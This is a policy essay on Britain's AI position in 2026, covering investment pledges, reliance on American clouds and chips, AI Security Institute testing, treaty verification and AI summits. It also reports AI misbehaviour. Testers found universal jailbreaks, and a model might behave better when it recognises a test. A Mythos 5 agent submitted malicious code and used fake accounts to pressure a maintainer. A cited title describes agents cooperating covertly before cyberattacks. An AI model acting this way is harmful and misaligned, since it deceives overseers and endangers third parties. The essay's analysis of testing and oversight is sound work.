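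No one has published a total for what the companies have spent. The closest official figure covers all British digital infrastructure, where investment fell by 4 per cent to £11.2 billion in 2025, according to *UK digital infrastructure just tripled on paper, not on site* (Stan, 2026). The companies made their pledges in mid-September, so any new money could only have been spent in the last three and a half months of the year. At the year's average rate, the whole sector would have invested about £3.3 billion in that time, much of it surely in projects already under way. By the end of 2025, the companies had therefore probably spent less than a tenth of the pledged £31 billion on new buildings and equipment.

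In 2026, OpenAI paused Stargate UK and Microsoft withdrew from Loughton, setting back two of the best-known projects. *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026) reports that other data centres had stalled in planning by October. Companies have still made new pledges. In June, *AMD, Nebius and Starmer pour billions into UK AI at LTW* (Dina, 2026) reported several billion pounds of them, including £2 billion from the American chipmaker AMD and £1.7 billion from Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam.

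These pledges give Washington less power over Britain than their size suggests, because the US government could not easily have made OpenAI or Microsoft build. Britain should therefore be wary of giving up frontier AI for investment that an American president promises on behalf of private companies. The investment also does little to increase British control. Alexander (2026) surveyed the industry in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* and found that much of the existing capacity was unused and that American technology giants were taking over the sector.

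### Dependence on American clouds and chips

Cloud companies rent out computing power and storage, so that customers do not need their own machines. British customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30 per cent a year since 2020, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025). The CMA is the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator. It gives these market shares for Britain and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) together:

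| Provider | Basic computing and storage, 2024 | Tools for building and running software, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon Web Services | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

The three American companies therefore have between 65 and 90 per cent of the market for basic computing and storage. They are also much stronger than their rivals in renting out AI chips and models. Fewer than 1 per cent of customers change provider in a year, partly because providers charge fees for moving data and software written for one cloud may not work on another.

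Public bodies are among the biggest cloud customers. They spent over £350 million on cloud hosting through a single government marketplace in 2022/23, according to the CMA's *Appendix K Public sector procurement*. If a ministry ran its fallback model on Amazon's servers, the US government could still cut off access by ordering Amazon to stop hosting the model.

The United States would find it hard to threaten a complete cloud cut-off, because its companies would lose billions of pounds and other foreign customers would start looking for alternatives. Restricting new chips would be easier, because the damage would build up slowly and Washington could adjust the pressure. Nvidia supplied the chips for Isambard-AI. It is so important that in 2024 the CMA added it to the five American technology giants at the centre of its concerns about AI, according to Linklaters' *Oops AI did it again*.

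Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) reported the government's hardware plan in June. The plan will not end Britain's dependence on American chips soon, because no British supplier could replace Nvidia for large training runs. AMD's investment may give British customers a second choice, but AMD is also American.

### What Britain has done under pressure

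Before he took office, Burnham suggested that he would regulate technology companies more firmly than Starmer had. Days before he became prime minister, British diplomats were reassuring Trump's officials that Burnham would not target American companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

Burnham had also promised to raise property taxes on out-of-town warehouses to pay for tax cuts for high street shops. His chancellor, John Healey, ruled out the increase. *Warehouse tax ‘dropped over fears of Trump trade war’* (Armstrong, 2026) reports a claim by Allen Simpson, head of the trade body UKHospitality, that officials feared a trade war if the tax hit Amazon. Simpson was lobbying for lower taxes on pubs and hotels, and some of what he had heard came from officials under Starmer. British retailers also opposed the tax, so fear of Trump may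 have been only one reason for dropping it.

The CMA's record on regulating large US technology companies is mixed. Its cloud inquiry recommended investigating whether Microsoft and Amazon should have "strategic market status", which would let the regulator set rules for how they treat customers and competitors. In March 2026 the CMA decided not to open those cases for the time being, which Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* calls surprising. But it did investigate Microsoft's business software, and in October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in that area. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). On the day of that proposal, the CMA also said that Microsoft and Amazon should do more to help cloud customers switch, and kept open the possibility of a full investigation,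 according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). The CMA is independent of ministers, although its chair stepped down in January 2025 after they intervened.

| Measure | Already in force? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services tax | Yes | Britain keeps it but will discuss it |
| Online Safety Act | Yes | Britain keeps it |
| Warehouse tax | No | The chancellor has ruled it out |
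| Special rules for Microsoft and Amazon's cloud services | No | The CMA has postponed an investigation |
| Special rules for Microsoft's business software | No | The CMA has proposed the first step |

The sample is small, and the last case goes against the pattern. But dropping a plan is much easier than repealing a law, because repeal makes the retreat obvious and, for a tax, loses revenue.

### Accepting a junior role, or defying Washington

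Promising not to build frontier AI would be an easy concession by this standard, since Britain would not have to close anything or lose tax revenue now. Washington could offer to drop its tariff threats in return. The Treasury might then favour the bargain to protect car or whisky exports, even if the AI terms were poor.

However, tying an AI agreement to trade would make access to frontier models less reliable. The Tech Prosperity Deal stalled partly because of rules on farm products, which have nothing to do with AI. If access to models depended on trade relations in the same way, a hospital could lose its AI because of a similar dispute.

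If Washington instead opposed an agreement, it could threaten tariffs before Britain signed, because joining would be a new measure. Britain sided with the United States in 2025, when both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. But in 2015 it joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank led by China, despite American objections. Germany, France and Italy quickly followed, and Washington did not punish them.

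The case of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, is more worrying. In January 2020 ministers allowed it a limited role in Britain's 5G networks, although American officials had warned that this could affect intelligence-sharing. In May the United States used its control of the supply chain to restrict Huawei's access to chips that depended on American technology. British security officials concluded that they could no longer be confident in Huawei's future equipment, and in July ministers banned operators from buying any more after the end of the year. Conservative MPs had also been demanding a ban, but the chip restrictions gave ministers a technical reason to change their minds after months of resisting political pressure.

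Britain would therefore probably not join an agreement that excluded the United States unless other large economies joined too. It would also have little reason to join without them, since the agreement would not bind the leading developers unless its members could regulate them through their own markets. Several large economies signing together would be more likely to manage that, and the United States would find it harder to punish them.

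### European and middle-power partners

The European Union is the obvious partner. On 20 November, Burnham agreed a package with it that the government values at up to £17 billion a year, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *'Costs cut'* (2026). That estimate covers the whole package and does not measure the value of cooperation on AI. The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) describes the two sides as "like-minded" partners facing shared threats. Shepherd's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (2026) describes proposals that would add cooperation on AI and cybersecurity.

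Europe could offer Britain more public computing power. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI, which uses the same type. The EU also has a large market and a law that lets it retaliate jointly when another country uses trade to coerce a member, though Britain would not have that protection while outside the EU. Europe cannot end Britain's dependence on American suppliers, because JUPITER's chips come from Nvidia and the CMA's market share figures show that the rest of Europe depends on the same cloud companies as Britain.

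Other countries could supply some of what Britain lacks. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korea makes most of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies chip-making materials. Canada has researchers and plenty of hydroelectric power. Ukraine has experience of using AI in war, and in August it signed a declaration with Britain on AI-enabled military capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *The UK and Ukraine have signed a declaration on AI-enabled military capabilities*).

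Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has urged middle powers to act together. If Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Japan each put £4 billion a year into a joint laboratory, its budget would be £20 billion, more than half of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. That would be enough for a serious attempt at a frontier model, but the members would have to agree on where to build the data centres and who could use the results. They would still need American chips, at least at first.

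## Does expertise in safety testing give Britain leverage?

Britain could bring to a joint laboratory a government body that has spent three years testing frontier models, which most of its partners lack. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has persuaded companies to strengthen their safeguards and has told ministers early what new models can do. This gives Britain influence but little leverage, meaning the ability to get something by threatening to withhold what another country or company needs. Companies can release their models without AISI, and Washington has its own testers.

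### From safety to security

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak remembers that the pace of development surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He gave a taskforce £100 million to study the most advanced models, and in November 2023 announced that it would become the AI Safety Institute. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. The institute was to inform governments and had no power to license or ban a model.

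Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It stopped working on bias and free speech and gained a team on criminal misuse. Kyle told Parliament that risks might also come "from the models themselves", so the institute kept studying whether people could lose control of AI, even though its new name suggested a focus only on hackers and terrorists.

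In 2025 AISI reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has a reserved share of the AIRR, the national programme that includes Isambard-AI. Testing takes far less compute than training because the tester only has to run a finished model, often on the developer's own machines. The hardware shortage that keeps Britain from training a frontier model is therefore much less of a problem for AISI.

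The October 2026 Budget gave AISI another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists three other security measures: £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £165 million for defence against biological threats. With AISI's funding, these come to £415 million. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) puts the whole AI package, including support for British companies, at more than £700 million.

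### What the tests have found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its cyber tasks by the skill and time a person would need for them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from roughly one in ten in early 2024. The length of the tasks they could complete, measured in human expert time, was doubling about every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen below five months by February 2026. Doubling every five months makes the tasks 5.3 times longer after a year, compared with 2.8 times when doubling takes eight months.

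According to the Trends Report, AISI's testers also found a universal jailbreak, which works on many different harmful requests, for every system they attacked. But companies had evidently improved their safeguards, since the testers needed about ten minutes to break one model's protection against biological misuse and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

In April 2026 AISI tested Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models. The hardest test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. A skilled hacker would need about 20 hours to do this, according to News Times (2026). Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. On separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could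 solve a year earlier, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. AISI judged it substantially more capable at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

Nobody defended the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result is therefore good evidence about small, poorly protected companies and weaker evidence about banks. It also provides little evidence about how many such attacks criminals will attempt, which depends on who can get hold of the model.

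Some of AISI's research needs no special access, so it could continue even if the companies stopped cooperating. For example, AISI found that two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. AISI also published a study in *Science* on AI and political persuasion, in which about 77,000 British adults talked to 19 models. Changes to training and prompts that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

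### The letter of 29 November

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the prime minister a four-page letter on 29 November 2026. His office published it the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Most of the attention went to its discussion of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models, and the directors thought that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

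They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their conclusion that on the current course AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. They said they believed this but remained "highly uncertain".

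The claim is careful, because a lack of evidence that safety methods will work is different from evidence that they will fail. The directors were making a judgement about the future, which no test could settle. A testing institute benefits when a government is worried about AI, but AISI already had its new money by then. Burnham read the conclusion to the Liaison Committee the day after the letter's date and used it to argue for his G20 compact.

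The most detailed public evidence on AI-driven research came from METR, a private American testing group. On 5 November it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's estimate that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. A tester needs access to information inside the company to do a study like that, but at least as of May, AISI's researchers were not receiving information about how the top models are trained.

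### How a test becomes influence

AISI depends on companies to give it access voluntarily. In *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, Dacombe (2026) calls this arrangement a system of patronage that depends on American companies and perhaps on their government. The White House's request in September showed how quickly access can stop. Even with access, testers learn less if they can only type questions into the finished product than if they get a version with the safeguards removed or can watch the safety filters at work. They will also find less in three days than in three weeks.

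AISI then has to find something that the company has missed. It has done so several times. In 2025 OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to attack, and AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in their biological safeguards. But AISI had also helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to the June ban. Nothing public suggests that Washington asked for AISI's opinion. Tests may also become less reliable as models improve, because a model that recognises a test can behave better than usual. AISI is studying how often that happens.

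Next, the company has to act on the finding. OpenAI said that some of AISI's reports led it to change its software and retrain its filters. Anthropic said that one AISI jailbreak made it redesign part of its safeguards, because a patch would have left similar attacks open. These are the companies' own accounts, and both like to appear cooperative, but neither gains much by inventing flaws in its products. Both fixes were fairly cheap, though. AISI is not publicly known to have stopped or delayed a launch, which would cost a company far more than a better filter.

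AISI's findings also have to reach ministers and change what they do. Two days after AISI published its Mythos results in April, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis wrote to business leaders (*AI cyber threats*, 2026) that AI models could now find software weaknesses that once took rare expertise to find. Anthropic had already announced what Mythos could do, but the ministers also had confirmation from their own staff. Without such confirmation, a government can't easily tell a warning from a sales pitch. AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so its advice may be worth more than outsiders can see.

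AISI does not always share its knowledge quickly, even within Britain. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting that MPs had requested in July. Even a fully informed minister has few ways to act on what AISI finds. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models (oliritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*), but Labour has not passed any. For now, if AISI found a serious danger in an American model, the government could do little more than ask the company to wait.

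Finally, other countries can adopt AISI's methods. In April, Liz Kendall said that many wanted to learn from its work on Mythos, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for free in 2024 and published more of its tools in June 2026. It also has agreements with Germany and Australia. When other governments use British tests, they start to share British ideas about what counts as dangerous, which could matter a great deal if they ever write a treaty. But a country that has learned the methods no longer needs AISI to run them, so releasing free software helps spread British standards but does little to make other countries dependent on Britain.

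### Who would miss AISI?

If Britain suspended all of AISI's tests to put pressure on Washington, the companies would lose a skilled second opinion that requires little from them. They could still launch their models, and American agencies could still examine them. British ministers would lose their early warning. Carrying out the threat would hurt Britain more than its targets, so nobody would believe it.

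Companies do value the work, though. AISI's testers are hard to replace at short notice. They also have no investors to please, and TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes this distance from the industry's conflicts of interest as one of the institute's attractions. A state body can also use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that a private tester would not normally see. The June ban gave companies a commercial reason to want thorough testing, because Anthropic would have kept Fable 5 on sale if someone had found and fixed the jailbreak before the launch.

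OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That suggests they want to work with British scientists, though the credits cost them less than their face value. The government is putting only £100 million into the lab, so the companies could provide up to two-thirds of its resources, which would make it heavily dependent on their goodwill.

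The companies also have other testers to choose from. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House also has its own framework for evaluating frontier models, which it decided not to publish. A developer that wants to avoid another ban has to satisfy the American tests, and AISI cannot easily offer to help it prepare for them because AISI may not have seen them. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent employee-level access and the right to publish their findings. If METR and others get that access, they will see more than AISI did in the spring. AISI could benefit too, if Anthropic counts it among those evaluators and Washington does not object.

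American testing has its own weaknesses. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's tests and of how the United States governs new risks. Washington may therefore welcome British help, which would explain why it gave way so quickly over AISI's access in October. But this does not show that Washington depends on that help.

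AISI could also lose its staff. Below the most senior level it pays up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service. In 2025, OpenAI's British company spent about 16 times as much on its average employee, including shares. Some testers will stay because they prefer public service or want to be free of a company's interests. Others will leave after two or three years, and the obvious places for them to go are the laboratories whose models AISI tests.

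If the companies stopped sharing new models, the remaining staff would probably lose their skills more slowly than people fear. AISI could still test closed models once they were on sale in Britain, and open-weight models at any time. If the open models are four to seven months behind and the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, the best open model can manage tasks about 40 to 60 per cent as long as the best closed one can. Testing models that recent would keep staff in practice. But AISI could no longer warn anyone before a launch or examine the safeguards from the inside, which is what the companies find most useful.

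British law could turn some of this expertise into leverage. If companies needed AISI's approval to sell a model in Britain, any that didn't get it would lose customers. The campaign group ControlAI wants a regulator that licenses frontier developers, and points out that the government has already promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. However, AISI gets its deepest access because companies regard it as a partner, and they might show a regulator only what the law required. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as delicate while calls for regulation grow. One solution would be to let another body make the legal decision, using AISI's results.

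Apart from any leverage over Washington, testing helps Britain because a country that depends on foreign models needs to know what it is buying. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, a guest article techUK published in April 2026, argues that control over AI includes being able to check independently what a system does, wherever it runs. The Ministry of Defence has more than 400 AI projects, and the article says British testers are capable but fragmented and too few for that much procurement. On this view, AISI makes it safer for Britain not to build frontier AI, though it does nothing to stop a supplier from cutting Britain off.

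### Could Britain verify an agreement?

An agreement to limit frontier AI would need someone to check that its members complied, and Britain is a natural candidate. The blogger tomsmilton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, thinks the country should invest early in this kind of checking, as it did in testing, for economic growth and international leverage. How well AISI's present skills would suit the work depends on what the agreement limited.

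| What the agreement limits | What an inspector would check | Does AISI do this now? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Whether a model can complete agreed tasks | Yes, this is its main work |
| Weak safeguards | How long experts need to break them | Yes |
| The size of training runs | Chips, electricity use and records in data centres | Hardly |
| Secret training | Chip sales, satellite pictures and intelligence | No, this is closer to GCHQ's work |

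A test of a finished model cannot show how much compute went into training it. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would need only about 10²⁶ in two years. An inspector who found an unexpectedly capable model could not tell whether its developer had broken a compute limit or used more efficient training methods. To enforce a limit set in FLOP, Britain would have to learn to inspect data centres, and it has few large ones to practise on.

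It is easier to check that a company is selling the same model it submitted for testing. An inspector can compute a hash, a short code derived from the whole file of weights. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash, so if the tested and sold models have the same hash, their weights are the same. The inspector doesn't have to keep a copy of the weights. But the hash does not cover the filters and tools around the model, which can also make it safer or more dangerous.

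Developers would worry about inspectors learning their secrets. Britain has worked on a similar problem with nuclear weapons. From 2007 it studied with Norway how a state without nuclear weapons could confirm that another state was dismantling a warhead, without learning how to build one. In a 2009 exercise the Norwegians played the nuclear state and the British played the inspectors. The two countries developed a device that measured the radiation from a sealed container and showed only whether the reading was as expected. An AI version might run agreed tests on a company's own computers and report only whether the model had passed. The inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody had tampered with the software, and that the model was not behaving well only because it recognised the test.

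### Would giving up frontier AI make Britain more trusted?

An inspector who studies training methods at OpenAI or Google learns things that would help a rival. If Britain had promised not to train frontier models, it would have less use for such secrets, and companies might show its inspectors more. The promise would add only a little trust at first, since Britain has no frontier programme that could use the secrets. The promise would matter more if the government began funding a national laboratory, because developers might then wonder whether AISI's staff talked to the people running it.

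But a promise not to build frontier AI could also leave British inspectors with less to see. If the agreement forbade frontier states to share their methods with anyone else, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to help others build bombs, American companies could not lawfully show British inspectors their training code. The nuclear restriction is why Britain and Norway needed a device that hid most of what it measured. An AI agreement would have to make an exception for inspectors, whether or not they came from a frontier state.

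Changes at home might do more for Britain's reputation as an inspector than the promise would. AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, which also runs AI strategy and buys from British AI companies. A foreign developer could reasonably ask whether its test results would be kept from officials who want British firms to win. A separate legal body with its own budget would reassure it more than an assurance from ministers. An inspector also needs a good safety record, and in July 2026 a Mythos 5 agent that AISI was testing submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) counts this incident among the year's warnings.

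China would be the hardest to convince. Whatever Britain promised about training models, it would still belong to Five Eyes, and Chinese officials would assume that anything a British inspector saw in a Chinese data centre would reach the NSA. They would probably be right to worry. China might accept British testers on an international team that included people from countries not allied with America, but it is very unlikely to accept Britain as the sole inspector.

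Britain would have less control over an international team than it has over AISI. In return, a treaty would give its testers the right to examine frontier models, which they can now do only with the companies' permission. The United States could still refuse them access, but that would break an agreement with every other member, which is riskier than quietly asking two companies to stop sharing. The right would cover only testing and would not oblige anyone to keep selling the models to British hospitals and businesses.

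## Has convening AI summits given Britain influence?

Since 2023, British governments have tried to get other countries to agree on how to handle frontier AI. They held the first international summit on AI safety, helped run the next one and will chair the G20 in 2027. Other countries have copied some British ideas, especially on testing. But the summits have produced no binding rules for governments or companies, no treaty gives AISI the right to examine anyone's models, and Britain has not passed a binding rule of its own.

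### From Bletchley to Delhi

Rishi Sunak held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The week before, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that it would not deliver an international regulatory framework but could be an important first step. This prediction was about right. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration committed them to little more than studying the risks and meeting again.

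On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with the leading developers that governments should help to test new models before release. This agreement was the summit's most useful result, but it took a long time to work. In 2024, MPs found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, which broke the Bletchley agreement, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. By August 2026, AISI had early access to almost every frontier model. The White House's request the following month showed that a voluntary promise made at Bletchley counted for little against the wishes of the US government.

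Bletchley also encouraged other countries to set up testing institutes. The United States announced one during the summit, Japan, Singapore and Canada followed, and in 2024 the institutes formed an international network. The United States might well have created its institute anyway, since President Biden had signed a broad order on AI safety two days before the summit. But Britain's AISI was the first, and the others have borrowed its methods.

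Britain and South Korea jointly hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish how they would measure severe risks and what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. About a dozen companies had published such a policy by early 2025. These policies gave outsiders a new way to check whether a company did what it had said it would, though each company sets its own limits and can rewrite them.

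Nobody can penalise a company for breaking the Seoul promises either. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking them by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full safety information. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and the matter ended there. Some of the promises have since become law elsewhere. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. The Seoul summit may have contributed little to this, because Anthropic had published such a policy even before the Bletchley summit.

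The longest-lasting product of the summits is the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned at Bletchley. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts write it, and AISI provides the staff. It summarises the evidence on what AI can do and how it might cause harm, but does not recommend policies. In January 2025, Kyle sent the first full edition to MPs in a letter that opened with the government's plans for AI and economic growth (Kyle 2025). The United States did not back the second edition, published in February 2026. The report gives governments a common set of facts, but it is hard to name a decision any of them took because of it.

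France hosted the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and put more emphasis on investment, jobs and the environment. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed its declaration, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not say enough about national security. Those were fair criticisms, but the declaration required so little that signing it would have barely constrained Britain. J.D. Vance, the US vice-president, had just warned the summit against paralysing AI with regulation, so Britain looked as if it was following Washington. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* concluded that the appetite for significant regulation had waned.

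India's summit, in Delhi in February 2026, was the largest. Britain, China and the United States all endorsed its voluntary declaration. Developers promised to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Britain announced £27 million for research on keeping AI under human control, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the funders. The money will fund useful work, but Britain could have raised it without a summit.

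| Government statement | Signatories | United States | China | Britain | What it asked governments to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed | Study the risks and meet again |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Work towards shared limits on severe risks by the next summit |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Promote open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
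| Delhi, 2026 | Nearly 90 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Cooperate voluntarily |

Only one text set governments a task and a deadline. China did not sign it, and the governments that did never produced the shared limits it called for. The only statements that both the United States and China signed were the two that asked for very little. Four summits are a small sample, but they suggest that a long list of signatures is poor evidence of the host's influence.

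### What Burnham announced in November

Andy Burnham wants the Manchester Compact to go further. In September he said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). On 30 November he gave MPs on the Liaison Committee his four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The Prime Minister's Office said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December.

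Most of this was still a plan. The immediate changes were in Whitehall, where Burnham created and chairs a cabinet committee on AI. The committee can settle arguments between ministers but has no power over developers. The offer to other countries could help those without a testing institute. AISI could train foreign testers, but its small technical staff could hardly test models for the whole G20.

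The compact would not be ready until the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The Straits Times reported that Burnham accepted the world could not wait that long to act. If progress continues at its recent pace, models will by then complete cyber tasks about five times as long as those they can complete now. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks the prime minister's timetable could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

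His model is Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 during the financial crisis, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Pagoulatos 2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. At the London summit in April 2009, Brown got leaders to set up the Financial Stability Board, which watches for dangers to the world's financial system. The board still exists, so a British summit can have lasting results. Around the start of September, its chair told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

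But Brown had advantages that Burnham lacks. The crisis had already damaged every member's economy, and the US government wanted a joint response. London was also one of the world's two main financial centres, so Brown could offer to regulate banks that mattered to everyone. Most of the important AI companies, by contrast, are American or Chinese.

A crisis might make agreement easier. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines how one could lead to global coordination. Burnham told MPs that an AI-assisted cyberattack in November had forced some Department for Work and Pensions services offline, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. The attacks were serious for Britain, but for the rest of the G20 they were nothing like the 2008 financial crisis.

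### Reactions at home and abroad

Burnham admitted he had needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister, and called it "unbelievable" how much the issue had grown since July. Pagoulatos reports that colleagues who know more about technology scorned these remarks in WhatsApp groups. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want something more formal than a compact, and have asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. A convention is normally a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, unlike a G20 agreement, which is not binding.

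On 1 September, before Burnham announced his plan, a White House official said that the United States would ask the G20 to create no new institutions for governing AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). That need not rule out the compact, because none of the four guardrails requires a new institution. But if nobody is responsible for checking whether members keep their promises, the compact could fail as the Seoul commitments did. Moveable Feed's *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026), a newsletter and therefore a fairly weak source, says that the G20 meeting approved American-backed guidelines for "flexible" governance and that China agreed to them.

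Canada is a more likely supporter, since it had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. China is harder to predict. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, but in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, and it may prefer leading that body to joining a Manchester compact. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on guardrails but needs the support of both the United States and China. Britain could go ahead with a smaller coalition, but that would leave out the countries where companies train nearly all frontier models.

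### The White House accord

The United States has its own arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Donald Trump and leading technology companies signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

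The accord is no more binding than the compact would be, but it is a deal with the companies that build the models, and it should produce auditors about ten months before the Manchester summit. If it works, American officials can argue that the compact is unnecessary.

Britain could also try to build on the accord. Outside auditors are close to what Burnham's guardrail on independent checks requires, so he might ask for the auditors to share their findings with other governments, or for AISI to help write the standards. Washington would find either request easier to accept than a new international body. But the companies made their promises to an American president, who can change the terms without asking Britain.

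### The law that Britain promised

Burnham's requests abroad would be more persuasive if Britain already had such rules at home. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Sunak's government decided not to legislate because it wanted to understand the risks first. In July 2024 the new Labour government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament, that it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Later that year Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would follow in 2025. Ministers then delayed it, reportedly to avoid diverging from Trump.

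In November 2025 a minister told the Lords, referring to AI legislation, "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). By February 2026 the government had published neither a draft bill nor a consultation, according to *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026), a briefing by Lord Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer who campaigns for an AI law. In May an MP pointed out that even Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, wanted mandatory vetting of models before release, and asked whether it was time to review Britain's voluntary approach. The minister who replied promised only "ongoing conversations".

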